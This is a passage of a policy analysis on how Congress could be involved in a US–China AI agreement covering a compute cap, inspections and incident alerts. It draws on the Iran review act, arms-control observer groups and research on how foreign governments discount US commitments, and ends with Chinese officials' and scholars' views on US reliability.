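The nonbinding nuclear deal with Iran is the clearest case. Before negotiators finished it, Congress passed a law requiring the president to submit any agreement with Iran for review, "regardless of the form it takes". The Senate vote was 98 to 1. The law did not give Congress a veto, and when opponents tried to reject the deal in September 2015, they had 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the number needed to end debate.

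Congress went further with the 2023 Taiwan law than it had with Iran, by requiring its approval for later agreements. Members were protecting powers they already used, over sanctions in the case of Iran and over foreign commerce in the case of Taiwan.

Members of Congress have similar reasons to watch an AI agreement presented as a trade deal. Roll Call reports that Elizabeth Warren has said Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China. If the administration put chip concessions into a tariff deal, she and the Republican sponsors of the chip bills could oppose it together. Congress could also copy the Iran law and require the president to submit any AI agreement with China, whatever he called it.

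A president could reduce this suspicion by giving different promises different labels, for example by presenting incident alerts as a hotline and testing methods as technology cooperation. Presenting a compute cap as trade or technology cooperation would gain little, because members of Congress would still vote on the statute it needs. Some might oppose the cap because the president had seemed to be avoiding a vote.

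## Bringing Congress into the talks before there is a text to approve

A president who will need votes for a compute cap can reduce that suspicion by involving members of Congress while negotiators can still change the terms. The simplest way is to brief them early. The president can also put members on the delegation, and the Senate can appoint observers to follow the talks. Congress can act more formally by passing a resolution stating its conditions, a law authorising the talks, or a law guaranteeing it a review of the result.

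### Early briefings

In an early briefing, officials tell party leaders and committee chairs what they plan to ask for and offer, and learn which terms would lose votes. The Trump administration seems to have done little of this before its June 2026 memorandum with Iran, which was meant to end the war that began in February. Trump announced the deal on 14 June, after both sides signed it electronically. The next day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said he did not know enough about the deal to judge it, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). Thom Tillis, another Republican, asked how he could take a secret deal seriously.

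Congress received the text on 18 June, the day after Trump formally signed it. Talking Points Memo's *Congress Receives Iran Deal and Some Senate Republicans Immediately Criticize It* (2026) reports that Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, said the same day that the memorandum "negotiates away the victories" of the war. He particularly disliked a planned $300 billion fund for rebuilding Iran. Wicker might have opposed the memorandum anyway, but an earlier briefing would have let him object in private, while negotiators could still change the fund.

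### Members on the delegation

Woodrow Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace conference in 1919, although Republicans had just won control of the Senate. In March, during the talks, the Republican senator Henry Cabot Lodge announced that more than a third of the next Senate opposed the League of Nations plan as it stood. Wilson won some changes in Paris but later refused the reservations Lodge wanted. In March 1920 the treaty fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

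Warren Harding, by contrast, put Lodge and the Senate's Democratic leader, Oscar Underwood, on the delegation to a naval conference in Washington in 1921, and the Senate approved the resulting limits on battleships by 74 votes to 1. In 1945 Franklin Roosevelt chose two senators, the Democrat Tom Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, and two House members to help negotiate the United Nations Charter. The Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2 a month after the delegates signed it.

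Members of Congress who help write an agreement have a reason to defend it to their colleagues. But few can leave Washington for long, and presidents insist on choosing the delegation themselves, as Biden did for the trade talks with Taiwan.

### A standing observer group

The Senate created its Arms Control Observer Group in January 1985, before new US-Soviet talks in Geneva. At that point, the Senate had approved none of the three nuclear treaties that presidents had signed with Moscow since 1974. The group's members, from both parties, travelled to Geneva, where they heard from American negotiators and met Soviet ones but did not negotiate themselves. The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty in 1988 and the first START treaty, on long-range nuclear weapons, by 93 to 6 in 1992.

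A successor, the National Security Working Group, monitored the New START talks with Russia in 2009 and 2010. Jon Kyl, one of its leading Republicans, had organised the defeat of the nuclear test ban treaty ten years earlier. He visited the negotiators in Geneva with the Democrat Dianne Feinstein and made clear that he wanted more money for the nuclear weapons complex. After the two presidents signed the treaty in April 2010, senators sent the administration more than 900 written questions. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 14 to 4 in September, and the full Senate approved it by 71 to 26 in December.

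Kyl voted no, even though President Obama had promised much of the money he asked for, but 13 other Republicans voted yes. An observer who will never support an agreement can still be useful, because the concessions he asks for may win over some of his colleagues.

An observer group for AI should include sceptics for the same reason. Jim Banks would be a good choice, since he wants safeguards on AI but rejects arms control with China. Other sceptics, such as Tom Cotton, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, might be unable to join rounds held in China, which imposed sanctions on them in 2020. The House would need observers too, because a cap on private companies requires a vote in both houses.

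### A resolution stating Congress's conditions

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on the coming climate talks in Kyoto. It said the United States should not sign any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

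The senators stated their conditions too late to help negotiators much. To meet them, American negotiators would have had to reopen, five months before the deadline, a bargain that the United States and other governments had made in Berlin in 1995, which applied the new limits only to developed countries. If the Senate had voted before the Berlin meeting, the administration could have refused those terms or decided not to seek a binding agreement.

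Resolutions can also encourage an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), nonbinding resolutions helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the founding agreement of the World Bank. Vandenberg sponsored the resolution that led to the North Atlantic Treaty, which the Senate approved by 82 to 13 in 1949.

A resolution on AI might say that China must accept the same compute cap on the same date, that the United States must be able to detect a secret training run, and that China must get no advanced chips in return. Negotiators could use it to show Chinese officials which concessions Congress would reject. But if China mainly wanted access to chips, the ban on chip concessions might end the talks.

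### A law authorising talks in advance

Congress can authorise an agreement before negotiators write it, and can also require a second vote on the finished text. The wording of the authorisation matters because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress may not dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of negotiations. A federal appeals court held that Congress could not order the secretary of state to negotiate on protecting sea turtles. The office accepts, however, that Congress can offer a faster vote to a president who pursues its objectives, as it did for trade agreements.

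A law on AI talks should therefore provide that the president "may" negotiate, and that Congress will vote on the agreement without amendments if it meets certain conditions. The law could also expressly authorise any significant limit on US forces, which would satisfy the 1961 arms control law. But supporters would need the votes of 60 senators before they could say what China had agreed to.

### A law guaranteeing review

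The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 let Congress review an agreement that President Obama did not plan to submit for approval. The House passed it by 400 to 25, and the Senate vote was slightly more lopsided. Within five days of reaching an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, the president must send Congress the text and all related documents and certify that the agreement meets US goals. The secretary of state must report on how well the United States can verify it. Congress then normally has 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 days for one submitted in the summer of 2015, and the president may not relax statutory sanctions during that period.

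Senator Bob Corker, one of the act's main architects, boasted that it took "power back from the president" (Jonas and Davidson 2022). But Congress could stop the 2015 deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. He therefore needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto and keep the deal, about half the number a treaty requires. In September the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal, but the vote had no legal effect, and a filibuster stopped the Senate from voting on disapproval.

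The act has no expiry date and covers nonbinding agreements, so it appears to apply to the 2026 memorandum with Iran. Iran reaffirmed in the memorandum that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during further talks. The United States promised to waive oil sanctions immediately. Trump sent the text to Congress within a day of signing it, but the Treasury lifted the oil sanctions on 22 June, 26 days before the review period was due to end.

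The administration thus followed the part of the act that was easy to follow and ignored the part that would have delayed the deal. It evidently did not send the certification, the verification report or the side agreements that officials had mentioned, according to the law professor Orde Kittrie in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*. The administration relied on a Justice Department opinion that it apparently did not show to Congress or the public. Vice President Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could lift the sanctions temporarily without Congress, Semafor reported.

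In Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, Jack Goldsmith rejects three arguments the government's lawyers might make: that the memorandum only postponed the nuclear questions, that the act covered only the 2015 deal, and that the act interfered with the president's power over diplomacy. But he doubts that anyone could enforce the act. Congress would need enough votes to override a veto, and courts would probably rule that members of Congress had no right to sue.

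Congress does not appear to have voted on a resolution of disapproval. The Treasury had reversed the oil relief by 24 July (Alpert 2026, *Expert Q&A*), and the war was still going on in November (Zengerle 2026, *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*). The review law does not seem to have caused either outcome.

A president could avoid a similar law on AI by calling a deal with China a framework for later talks. Congress could make that harder by requiring its approval, as it did for later trade agreements with Taiwan, and by withholding money until it received every document. A review law is also stronger if private companies need a legally valid agreement before they can act. For example, US companies cannot export nuclear reactors to Saudi Arabia without an agreement that meets the Atomic Energy Act, which gives Congress 90 days of continuous session to review it.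 The administration sent Congress such an agreement on 24 July 2026 and appears to have let the review period run. ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that House Democrats proposed a bill to block the agreement. The agreement should still take effect in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

Congress hardly needs a review law for the compute cap, because the cap cannot bind companies until Congress passes a statute. A review law would matter more for concessions the president can make alone, such as relaxing chip controls that no statute requires.

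### Does consultation win votes?

Some of the treaties that senators helped to negotiate were already popular, so the large majorities for them may make consultation look more valuable than it was. The Senate voted 85 to 5 in favour of an international organisation in 1943, before any senator joined the delegation for the UN Charter. Vandenberg, a former isolationist, had also come to support the idea before Roosevelt appointed him. Reagan's missile treaty would probably have passed without Senate observers in Geneva.

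Other agreements failed despite consultation. President Carter's administration let members of Congress attend the SALT II talks on nuclear weapons as advisers, but the Senate never voted on that treaty, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The National Security Working Group existed when the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Wilson's defeat is not clear evidence that consultation helps either, since he might have won without it if he had accepted Lodge's reservations.

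A bias in the other direction may make consultation look less effective than it is, because presidents have most reason to consult when they expect a close vote, as Obama did with New START. There are too few treaties to separate these effects with much confidence.

There is better evidence that consultation helps negotiators learn what senators want. Kyl's demand for nuclear spending and the Senate's conditions for Kyoto were clear before the final decisions. Consultation could also win over a few senators who like an agreement but resent being left out. That might be enough if supporters need only four Republicans. It would probably not win over 11 for a compute cap, because Banks and many of his colleagues object to the cap itself.

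### What early involvement costs

Anyone who knows the American position can leak it. Suppose US negotiators have asked for broader inspections but would accept inspections of only the largest data centres. If China learned this from a newspaper, it would have no reason to offer more. Officials can tell congressional observers which terms the United States will refuse without revealing what it would accept, but those who feel misled may turn against the agreement.

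Involving Congress early also gives opponents time to organise. Nvidia and Leading the Future could start lobbying against a cap months before supporters had a text to defend. Senators who publicly demand a condition may find it hard to accept less later. Before the talks ended, opponents could also use the annual defence bill to forbid spending on a joint inspection body. That would be painful, but less damaging than Congress rejecting the agreement after China had signed.

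Critics of review laws worry most about delay. Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) argues that a wait of about 35 days for sanctions relief could have wrecked an agreement to end a war, and that Congress should repeal INARA. FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026), which Kittrie co-wrote, replies that an agreement will not last without support in Congress. The case for speed is strong in a war, and would also be strong for incident alerts after a serious AI accident. It is weaker for a compute cap, which would have to wait for a statute anyway.

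### A timetable for the example agreement

The new Congress runs from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029. This timetable assumes that negotiators use an ordinary act of Congress for the compute cap and inspections, and let incident alerts go ahead separately.

| Period | Talks with China | Work with Congress |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | Incident alerts begin under the existing understanding | Officials brief the new leaders and committee chairs; both houses appoint observers |
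| March–June 2027 | Talks open on the cap, inspections and chips | Observers hear from negotiators after each round; the Senate votes on a resolution of conditions |
| July–December 2027 | The two sides exchange drafts and try out inspection methods at government sites | Congress votes on a law authorising the agreement and guaranteeing a vote without amendments |
| January–March 2028 | The two sides make their final concessions and sign | Observers read the near-final text; committees debate a draft of the implementing bill |
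| April–July 2028 | China completes its own approval | The president submits the text, a verification report and the bill; both houses vote within 45 session days |
| September–December 2028 | The cap and inspections start together once both countries have approved them | Congress can still vote if the earlier steps run late |

The vote in late 2027 is the most important step, because the law would need 60 votes in the Senate. If it failed, negotiators could drop the cap and inspections and continue with shared testing and a promise about nuclear launches. China would lose less than if Congress rejected a signed agreement, because it would not yet have made its final concessions.

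Because the Senate does not meet every day, the 45 session days would take about three and a half months, leaving little room for delay before the August recess and the presidential campaign. The Senate could vote in the lame-duck session after the November 2028 election, as it did for New START, but some senators might vote no because of the timing. In 2012, 36 Republicans pledged to oppose any treaty brought up in that year's lame-duck session. The implementing bill would expire if Congress had not passed it by 3 January 2029, and supporters would have to start again with a new Congress and, from 20 January, a new president.

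## How foreign governments discount a US promise that lacks legislation

A government that signs an AI agreement with the United States in 2028 will know that a new president takes office on 20 January 2029. It will discount the American promise because the new president may cancel it, Congress may never pass the law it needs, or a court may strike that law down. The size of the discount affects what the government offers in return and whether it insists that the United States act first.

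### What a costly approval process tells other governments

Presidents can usually make an executive agreement with far less effort than a treaty. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that they sometimes choose a treaty because the effort gives other governments evidence that they mean to comply. A president who expected to break a promise would not spend months winning over senators.

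Seeking legislative approval shows that a president is sincere only if approval is hard to get, but not too hard. Suppose a president who will keep an agreement would put more effort into winning approval than one who only wants the signing ceremony. If approval takes more effort than the insincere president would make but less than the sincere one would, only the sincere president will seek it. If it takes more than either would make, neither will seek it, and other governments learn nothing from the choice of an executive agreement. Getting 67 votes in today's Senate may often be that hard.

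Martin's model predicts that presidents will use treaties for the agreements that bring the largest benefits, and she tested it on US agreements from 1980 to 1999. But senators could also produce this pattern by insisting on voting on important agreements, whatever the president wants to signal.

A more serious objection is that the signal shows the current president's intentions rather than those of later presidents. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discusses James Fearon's distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A government sinks costs when it gives something up now to show that it is serious, and ties its hands when it makes backing out later more damaging to itself. A long Senate campaign mainly sinks costs. President Obama probably intended to keep the nuclear deal with Iran, but his intentions did not bind Donald Trump. The Senate vote itself is more informative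 about the future, because it shows how much support the agreement has in the party that may win the next election.

In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), Oona Hathaway argues that a congressional-executive agreement can bind the United States for longer than a treaty, because the statute behind it stays in force after a president withdraws. If the agreement capped compute, the statute would keep the US cap in place, which is most of what China would want. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, discusses her prediction alongside Martin's, which favours treaties.

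### How long US agreements last

The law professor Julian Nyarko compared treaties with executive agreements in a 2019 study of US agreements from 1982 to 2012. He recorded when each agreement disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's yearly list, and applied survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. Treaties stayed on the list longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and divided government. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a summary on Cambridge University Press's website, compares the treaty to a "pinky promise".

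Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not account for how long governments meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements in his data covered sales of surplus American crops. The United States made four of these with Taiwan in about a decade, changing the goods and quantities each time. The cooperation continued even though the old agreements ended. Among the 76 agreements involving the United States in Koremenos's own random sample of 234 from around the world, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with unpredictable conditions.

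Nyarko's result therefore doesn't show that putting the same promise in a treaty would make it last longer. It is also weak evidence about agreements that Congress votes on individually, because many of the agreements he classes as congressional-executive, including the crop sales, relied on existing statutes.

Koremenos adds that a short agreement can be more credible than a permanent one. The 1962 coffee agreement divided the export market among producing countries for a limited period. African producers expected to grow, so they would not accept permanent quotas, while Brazil wanted to protect its large share. By 1983, later agreements had cut Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. A compute cap would face similar pressure as algorithms improved. A five-year cap that both countries expected to renegotiate might therefore survive better than one with no end date.

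### A formula for the discount

A foreign government can estimate a promise's value from two probabilities. Let q be the chance in any year that the sitting president, Congress or a court ends the promise, and let c be the chance that a new president cancels it on taking office. The chance that the promise survives to the end of year t is:

(1 − q)^t × (1 − c)^n

Here n is the number of new presidents who have taken office by then. Adding these chances for every year gives the expected number of years the United States will keep the promise. Multiplying that number by the value of one year gives the promise's expected value.

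The table applies this to a ten-year promise that starts in January 2027, assuming that new presidents take office in 2029 and 2033. The values of q and c are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI agreements.

| Illustrative numbers | Nonbinding commitment | Legislated commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of reversal (q) | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that each new president cancels (c) | 40% | 5% |
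| Expected years kept, out of ten | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Discount over ten years | 53% | 15% |
| Discount over the first two years | 7% | 3% |
| Chance of lasting all ten years | 22% | 74% |

Legislation makes little difference in the first two years of a US promise, before any new president takes office. It matters much more when the promise's value depends on many years of compliance. Incident alerts are useful from the first week, so China could accept a nonbinding promise to provide them and discount it only slightly.

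A cancelled compute cap could leave China worse off than no agreement, because China might have held back its own laboratories for years while American companies kept enough chips to race ahead. The formula so far leaves out this loss. If the loss were as large as the value of five good years, the nonbinding promise would be worth only 0.8 good years, compared with 7.1 for the legislated one. Even 0.8 is too high, because American companies could lawfully ignore a nonbinding cap from the start.

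### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

The Iran nuclear deal is the clearest example of a promise that a new president cancelled. In March 2015, during the talks, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders. They suggested that the Iranians might not fully understand the US Constitution (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*) and warned that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen" (Texas Public Radio, 2015). Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that such a revocation would violate international law.

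Iran accepted the deal anyway, but some of its concessions were harder to reverse than the US ones. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States waived sanctions but left the sanctions laws in place, so a president had to keep renewing the waivers. Iran kept some protection against a US exit by storing about 13,000 centrifuges instead of destroying them.

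Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019.

A law would have made it harder for Trump to restore the sanctions on Iran, but Obama could not have got one through Congress. Fifty-eight senators had opposed the nuclear deal, so he had to choose between a nonbinding commitment and no deal.

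When President Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA), Iran asked for guarantees. In February 2022 its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress or its leaders issue a political statement supporting the agreement (Sinaiee 2022, *Tehran Suggests US Congress Commits To JCPOA As A Guarantee*). Such a statement would have had no legal force, but it would have shown Iran how much opposition to expect. According to Iran International, the Biden team answered that a president cannot speak for a successor. The two governments never revived the deal.

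In 2026 Iran wanted the United States to act first. Before the June memorandum, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran would not sign a final agreement unless Washington met its commitments within 60 days (ANI's *Iran Warns No Final Nuclear Deal Without Terms Met* (2026)). The text in Axios' *READ* (2026) made talks on that agreement conditional on the United States starting to lift its naval blockade, allow oil sales and release frozen funds, and on Iran starting to let ships through the Strait of Hormuz.

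The US–Iran memorandum also required a binding UN Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) explains that this would make up for the deal's uncertain legal status. The United States could not repeal such a resolution alone, because Russia or China could veto the repeal. But Trump left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal even though the Security Council had endorsed it.

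Fighting resumed two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Chatham House notes that Iran had little reason to trust US commitments after two attacks within a year. Iran therefore discounted US promises partly because of the two countries' recent history, which no vote in Congress could have changed.

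### Paris and North Korea

Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without a vote in Congress. To make that possible, American negotiators had insisted at the last minute that rich countries "should", not "shall", set economy-wide emissions targets. The United States left in 2020 under Trump, rejoined in 2021 under Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump. Other countries stayed after both departures, partly because each sets its own target and none had made its membership depend on US membership. An agreement between two rivals to cap compute would be far less likely to survive if one of them left.

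The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea was nonbinding and depended on money from Congress. North Korea froze the reactors that made its plutonium. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two safer reactors and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. President Clinton wrote to Kim Jong Il that he would use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, but that any reactors the United States provided directly in their place would need Congress's approval. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans who disliked the deal won both houses.

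Oil deliveries were often late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. Critics of the deal have a strong argument that a firmer American promise would not have saved it, because North Korea cheated. Its defenders can reply that the United States had already given North Korea reasons to hedge. Both may be right, and a government that expects the other side to default has more reason to cheat.

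### Allies' trade deals after the tariff ruling

A US promise can also lose its legal basis while the president who made it still wants to keep it. In July 2025 the European Union agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, and Trump agreed to limit US tariffs on most European goods to 15 per cent. The US side of the deal relied on emergency orders, without a vote in Congress. When the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers act did not authorise tariffs, the European Parliament stopped work on the laws that would carry out the EU's side.

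After a ruling struck down US tariffs on European goods, Trump replaced them with a new tariff. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, said in the Parliament's *EU–US trade legislation* that the new tariff came on top of ordinary duties and would raise the total on some goods above 15 per cent. He wanted "clarity, stability and legal certainty" before proceeding. The committee had already postponed its vote once, in January, after Trump threatened European countries over Greenland.

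On 26 March the European Parliament approved the main law by 417 votes to 154, with new safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a "sunrise" clause, under which the EU would cut its tariffs only after the United States met its commitments, and a "sunset" clause, which would end the cuts on 31 March 2028. The former EU trade negotiator Ignacio García Bercero argued in The Parliament Magazine's *The European Parliament backs unpopular U.S. trade deal* that the cuts should instead expire in the next US president's first year, when the two sides could negotiate a more balanced agreement.

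The final version moved the expiry date to 31 December 2029 (European Parliament, *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*). It also lets the European Commission suspend the cuts if US tariffs on goods made with European steel and aluminium are still above 15 per cent at the end of 2026. The negotiators dropped the sunrise clause (Arab News, *EU agrees to implement US trade pact after Trump threats*). The Parliament approved this version by 440 votes to 151 in June (Gijs, 2026, *EU Parliament passes transatlantic trade deal*), and the member governments approved it before Trump's deadline of 4 July.

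Japan and South Korea seem to have reacted more cautiously. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion in return for lower tariffs, and both appear to have kept their deals after the ruling. Both rely on American troops for their defence, and Trump could still use other laws to impose tariffs on their cars. In January he had threatened to raise tariffs on South Korea because its parliament had not yet passed a law to carry out its side of the deal, although Congress had not passed one for the American side.

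All three partners doubted or had reason to doubt the American promise, but none abandoned its deal because they had too much to lose from a trade war. The EU responded to its doubts by including an expiry date and a power to suspend in the terms. China has more bargaining power over AI than these allies had over tariffs, so it could demand stronger safeguards or refuse a deal.

### Treaties that presidents left

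Senate approval did not stop presidents from leaving three major arms control treaties.

| Commitment | Approval in Congress | In effect for the United States | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Senate | 1972–2002 | Bush withdrew on six months' notice |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Senate | 1988–2019 | Trump withdrew on six months' notice, accusing Russia of cheating |
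| Open Skies Treaty | Senate | 2002–2020 | Trump withdrew on six months' notice, accusing Russia of violations |
| Agreed Framework | None | 1994–2002 | Oil deliveries stopped |
| Iran nuclear deal | None | 2016–2018 | Trump left without a notice period |
| Paris Agreement | None | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 | Trump withdrew twice, each time on a year's notice |

The three treaties lasted 18 to 31 years, much longer than the other commitments. But the table includes only commitments that ended, so it cannot show how often either kind fails. The 1963 hotline agreement with Moscow also never went to the Senate, and it has lasted more than 60 years because both governments still want it.

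The notice periods were useful in themselves because they gave the other side time to prepare. Russia had six months before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, while Iran got no such warning.

Treaty status may also protect a commitment less than it once did. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Russia and the United States let New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, expire on 5 February 2026.

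Congress can try to make it harder for a president to leave an agreement. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. It could write a similar rule for an AI agreement, but other governments would be unwise to count on it, because the Justice Department claims that withdrawal is the president's decision alone and no court has ruled on the NATO law.

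### What else lowers the discount

A government that distrusts a promise can ask for it to be carried out in stages. If the United States and China each limited a few data centres at a time, neither would risk much by going first, and each could stop if the other did. But both may wait for the other to begin, as nearly happened with the EU's sunrise clause. Small steps also work badly for a compute cap, because one secret training run could be enough to gain a decisive lead.

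Verification shortens the time between a breach and its discovery. Koremenos points out that monitoring lets governments answer violations in kind even when an agreement has no formal punishments. If inspectors in American data centres could report an oversized training run within days, China could resume its own training before it had lost much. This reduces the loss from cancellation in the formula but leaves q and c unchanged, because inspections don't prevent a president from withdrawing openly.

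Promises also become more reliable when governments carry them out in ways they cannot easily undo. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, so leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention would not bring them back. A compute cap would be easy to undo unless it came with a rule, like the one in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, requiring a departing country to give up its large chip clusters.

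Companies that profit from an agreement may be the best protection against a new president abandoning it. Trump considered leaving NAFTA in 2017, but farmers and manufacturers who sold to Mexico and Canada lobbied hard against it, and he renegotiated it instead. The Iran deal had few such defenders. Boeing had agreed to sell Iran 80 aircraft, with a list price of $16.6 billion, but lost the sale when Trump withdrew.

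In the example, if businesses could cut the chance of a new president cancelling the nonbinding promise from 40 to 10 per cent, its expected life would rise from 4.7 to 6.8 years without any new law. Shared testing might gain business defenders if Chinese and American customers accepted the same safety tests and developers no longer had to repeat them. A compute cap would gain few, since firms that build monitoring equipment would want to keep it but chipmakers and developers could earn far more from its repeal.

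## What Chinese officials and scholars say about the reliability of US commitments

How far China discounts US promises depends on how much its leaders trust Washington, which they rarely discuss in public. But Chinese officials, scholars and journalists do write about broken trade truces, changes of president and hostile legislation in Congress. In 2026 most of them judged US reliability by what Trump agreed with Xi and whether US officials then carried it out, and hardly anyone asked whether Congress had approved it.

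### Official statements and white papers

In a June 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused the first Trump administration of going back on its word three times during trade talks. In one case, the two governments announced on 19 May 2018 that they would not fight a trade war, and ten days later the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs. In an April 2025 white paper, Beijing accused the United States of failing to honour the "Phase One" trade deal of 2020. Beijing complained about what US officials had done, not about Trump having made the deal without a vote in Congress.

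China's commerce ministry objects most sharply to export controls that the United States imposes during a trade truce. In June 2025, three weeks after the two countries agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs, the ministry said that US measures on AI chips, chip-design software and student visas broke the understanding reached there. In October it complained that Washington had announced a series of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, within about 20 days of talks in Madrid.

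Chinese officials have been milder about US withdrawals from international agreements. The foreign ministry expressed regret when Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and concern when he announced a second exit from the Paris Agreement in 2025. But during the talks on reviving the Iran deal, Chinese officials argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving and should therefore lift its sanctions.

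Beijing denies that Congress may undo a president's promise. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the foreign ministry said that Congress, as part of the US government, must follow that government's one-China policy. China also rejects the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, a few months after President Carter recognised Beijing. It says the United States cannot put a domestic law above its international obligations. International law forbids a state from using its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty, but the United States does not regard its joint communiqués with China as treaties. This position gives Beijing a reason not to ask publicly for congressional approval of an agreement, because asking would suggest that a president's word is not enough.

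At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". A commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, *一见·中美八点成果共识，这一点为何居首？* (2026), explains that fairness means neither country seeks a one-sided absolute advantage, and that reciprocity means they deal with each other's concerns as equals. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then described the AI dialogue as part of this relationship, but insisted that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

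Xi mentioned Congress indirectly when he supported wider exchanges between the two countries' legislatures, according to Xinhua's *在中美关系发展史上写下浓墨重彩的一笔* (2026). He included this in a list that also covered diplomats, trade officials and police, and did not connect it to approving agreements.

### Scholars on Congress, agencies and the next president

*Fragile Stability* (2026), one of the most detailed assessments written before the 2026 summits, argues that people inside the US government could disrupt Trump's China policy in several ways. It is by Jia Qingguo, a Peking University professor who also sits on the standing committee of China's main political advisory body. Senior officials can push tougher measures, as the State Department did in 2025 when it threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas, a threat that lasted until Trump said publicly that he welcomed the students. Members of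 Congress can pass laws on China, and Jia cites an act on contacts with Taiwan that passed the House in May 2025 and the Senate that November.

Agencies can also act without instructions from political leaders, as Jia says they did with the affiliates rule and with the port fees that the United States began charging Chinese ships in October 2025. If he is right, a president who wants to keep a promise must also control the departments that issue the rules. Jia nevertheless saw an unusual opportunity in 2026, because about 70 per cent of Republican voters backed Trump and few Republican politicians dared to oppose him openly. Trump's protection from opposition within his party depends on his own popularity and would not automatically pass to his successor.

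Wu Xinbo of Fudan University asks whether Trump might "flip-flop" again, as he did in his first term. In *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Wu answers that China is now stronger and that Trump learned from the 2025 trade war that he has to deal with China. He attributes the present stability to China's struggle rather than to American goodwill. He still expects American conservatives to obstruct the relationship, and he warned in May that the midterm elections would create new difficulties.

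Wu hopes the new stability will last three years or longer. *New vision for stable, constructive ties*, by another Fudan scholar, Zhao (2026), describes the framework as guidance for "the next three years and beyond". Trump leaves office in January 2029, so the stability and the framework would last that long only if the next president kept them going.

Scholars disagree about how much a new president would change US policy. Jia presents Trump as a break with Washington's hardline consensus, which a successor could restore. *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* (Wang and Jiang 2026) treats Trump's second-term strategy as a more radical continuation of his first term and of Biden's policy. Wang and Jiang, who work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institute, expect a long stalemate whose course will depend partly on US domestic politics. On their reading, China should expect pressure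 whoever wins in 2028.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan's AI governance centre, links the lapse of the AI talks to the change of president in 2025. But Biden's officials had not held the promised second round either.

### Readings of the summits

After the Beijing summit in May, the Fudan researchers called chip sales the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether both sides are sincere about AI talks. They noted that Trump first told reporters export controls "didn't come up" and then said they did. They also cited the MATCH Act, then moving through the House, as evidence that pressure for tighter controls had not eased.

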